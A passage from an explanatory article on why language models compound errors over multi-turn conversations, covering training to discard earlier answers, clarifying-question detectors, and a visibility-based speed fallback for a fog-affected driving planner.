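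Loci also needs a known set of candidates, a visible failure and a reliable way to check a constraint. A moving car may have none of these. Nobody can list every possible road scene the way a booking system lists flights, although a designer could narrow the question to whether the lane ahead is clear. A traveller can reject a flight with little harm, but the first sign of a bad driving plan may be an emergency stop or a collision. In the experiments, the user always answered checks correctly. Morosini and colleagues suggest that a specialised tool could do the checking instead. In a car, this might be lidar, if it can detect what the camera has missed.

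Fog also causes a problem with the probabilities, because Loci multiplies the factors for different constraints as if misreadings were independent. If one patch of fog led the model to write that no car is ahead, that no gap is closing and that the road is clear, that single misreading would count as three pieces of evidence. With the numbers from the flight example, a scene with a car in it would get a weight of 0.1³ = 0.001, compared with 0.9³ = 0.729 for an empty road.

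### Training models to let go of earlier answers

Two research groups have trained models to handle long conversations better, using the fact that the same model usually does better when it gets the whole task in one message. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained models to wait or ask for missing details rather than guess. They then ran two versions of each model on the same problem. The original model, used as the teacher, received all the information in one message. The student received it piece by piece, with its own earlier replies in the context, and learned to match the teacher's token probabilities in the final answer.

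Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on split maths problems rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, slightly above the 71.5% it had scored with all the pieces in one message. The largest model tested, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, compared with the 89.4% it scored with one message. Across five models, the training recovered at least 75% of the lost accuracy. Learning to wait and ask raised Llama 3.1 8B only to 55.6%, and learning from the teacher added another 16 points.

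*Breaking Contextual Inertia* uses reinforcement learning instead. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, reward a correct final answer and add a smaller reward based on the model's own single-message behaviour:

R = R_correct + α × R_anchor

R_anchor is the geometric mean of the probabilities the original model assigns to the answer's tokens when it sees everything in one message. Training uses only conversations where the model does better with a single message, so that it doesn't learn from a poor reference.

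In one of their tests, which is close to corrupted input, the user states a maths problem with false values and corrects them in later turns. Training with the anchor raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on this test from 66.9% to 82.2%, but ordinary reinforcement learning, without the anchor, raised it to 83.6%. Across four models, the anchor's effect compared with ordinary reinforcement learning ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 2.0. The anchor helped more when the user only added details, with gains of 4 to 8 points.

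Chen, Zhang and colleagues also report that more than 70% to 90% of multi-turn errors come from earlier replies. They used GPT-4o to attribute the errors in failed conversations on problems that the models could usually solve in one message. In the stricter deletion experiment by Li, Li and colleagues, removing all the earlier answers rescued only about half of the failures. The figures don't contradict each other, since the models and tasks differ and deletion also removes useful text, but the lower one is a better guide to what repairing the history could achieve.

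It is unclear how much of this training would carry over to multi-turn chain-of-thought. Chen, Wu and Leskovec distinguish their setting from chain-of-thought, in which the model has the full task from the start. Their teacher is useful because it receives the information in an easier form. In the rebuilt DriveVLM, a single-prompt teacher would receive the same foggy frames and might be less accurate than the system it was teaching.

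A teacher model could instead receive the clear image while the student receives a version with artificial fog. The student might then learn to detect faint evidence of a car, but it might also learn to guess what the fog has hidden. Robust-R1's training may encourage the same kind of guessing.

### Waiting, asking and abstaining

A model that knows it lacks information can avoid adding a false answer to the history in the first place. In Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a simple detector reads a model's internal state at each turn and estimates whether the user has given enough information. If not, the model asks one clarifying question, and a simulated user answers it from the details not yet revealed. These are the shares of 423 conversations that ended in success:

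| | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Ask at random turns | 51.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% |
| Ask when the detector fires | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Ask whenever information is missing | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Restate everything before the final answer | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |

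The detector timed its questions fairly well. Between 74% and 88% of them came when information was missing, and it did much better than asking at random. But Qwen3.5-9B did worse with the detector than with no intervention, and restating everything worked at least as well as the detector for every model. Even a perfect detector, which asks whenever information is missing, left Qwen3.5-9B below its original score. Much of the remaining difficulty is in how the models use the answers. Kamiński and colleagues advise against using their detector as a safeguard.

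Detectors trained on single questions also failed in dialogues. In 74% to 98% of conversations, they classified the information as sufficient one or two turns too early. A detector that can identify an unanswerable text question may therefore be unreliable at detecting whether a foggy image shows enough of the road.

A model also can't abstain if the other party needs an answer before supplying the missing information. Chen, Zhang and colleagues make this point about users who correct a model's first attempt. The problem is worse in a car, which keeps moving while the model waits. At 100 km/h, it covers about 28 metres a second, so a passenger would have little time to understand a question and reply. If the planner produces no path, something else has to determine what the car does next.

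A safe fallback therefore has to be an action that the designer has chosen in advance, and it has to be reasonably safe even if the missing information turns out to be bad news. In fog, this could mean driving slowly enough to stop within the distance that the sensors can reliably cover. If that distance is d, the delay before braking is t and the deceleration is a, the speed v must satisfy

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

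With 50 metres of reliable visibility, a half-second delay and gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, the limit is about 16 metres per second, or 57 km/h. At that speed, a vehicle can stop in time for a stationary obstacle but not for a vehicle coming the other way.

Slowing down has some of the benefits of asking a question, because new frames may show a hidden vehicle more clearly as the car approaches it. Stopping completely may be worse than driving slowly, because a car behind could run into the stopped car in the fog.

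The estimate of d would have to come from a separate measurement of visibility or from another sensor, not from the model's list of objects, because "Critical objects: none" might itself be the error. The fallback should also take effect whenever d becomes too short for the current speed, even if the model's output confidently describes the road as clear.
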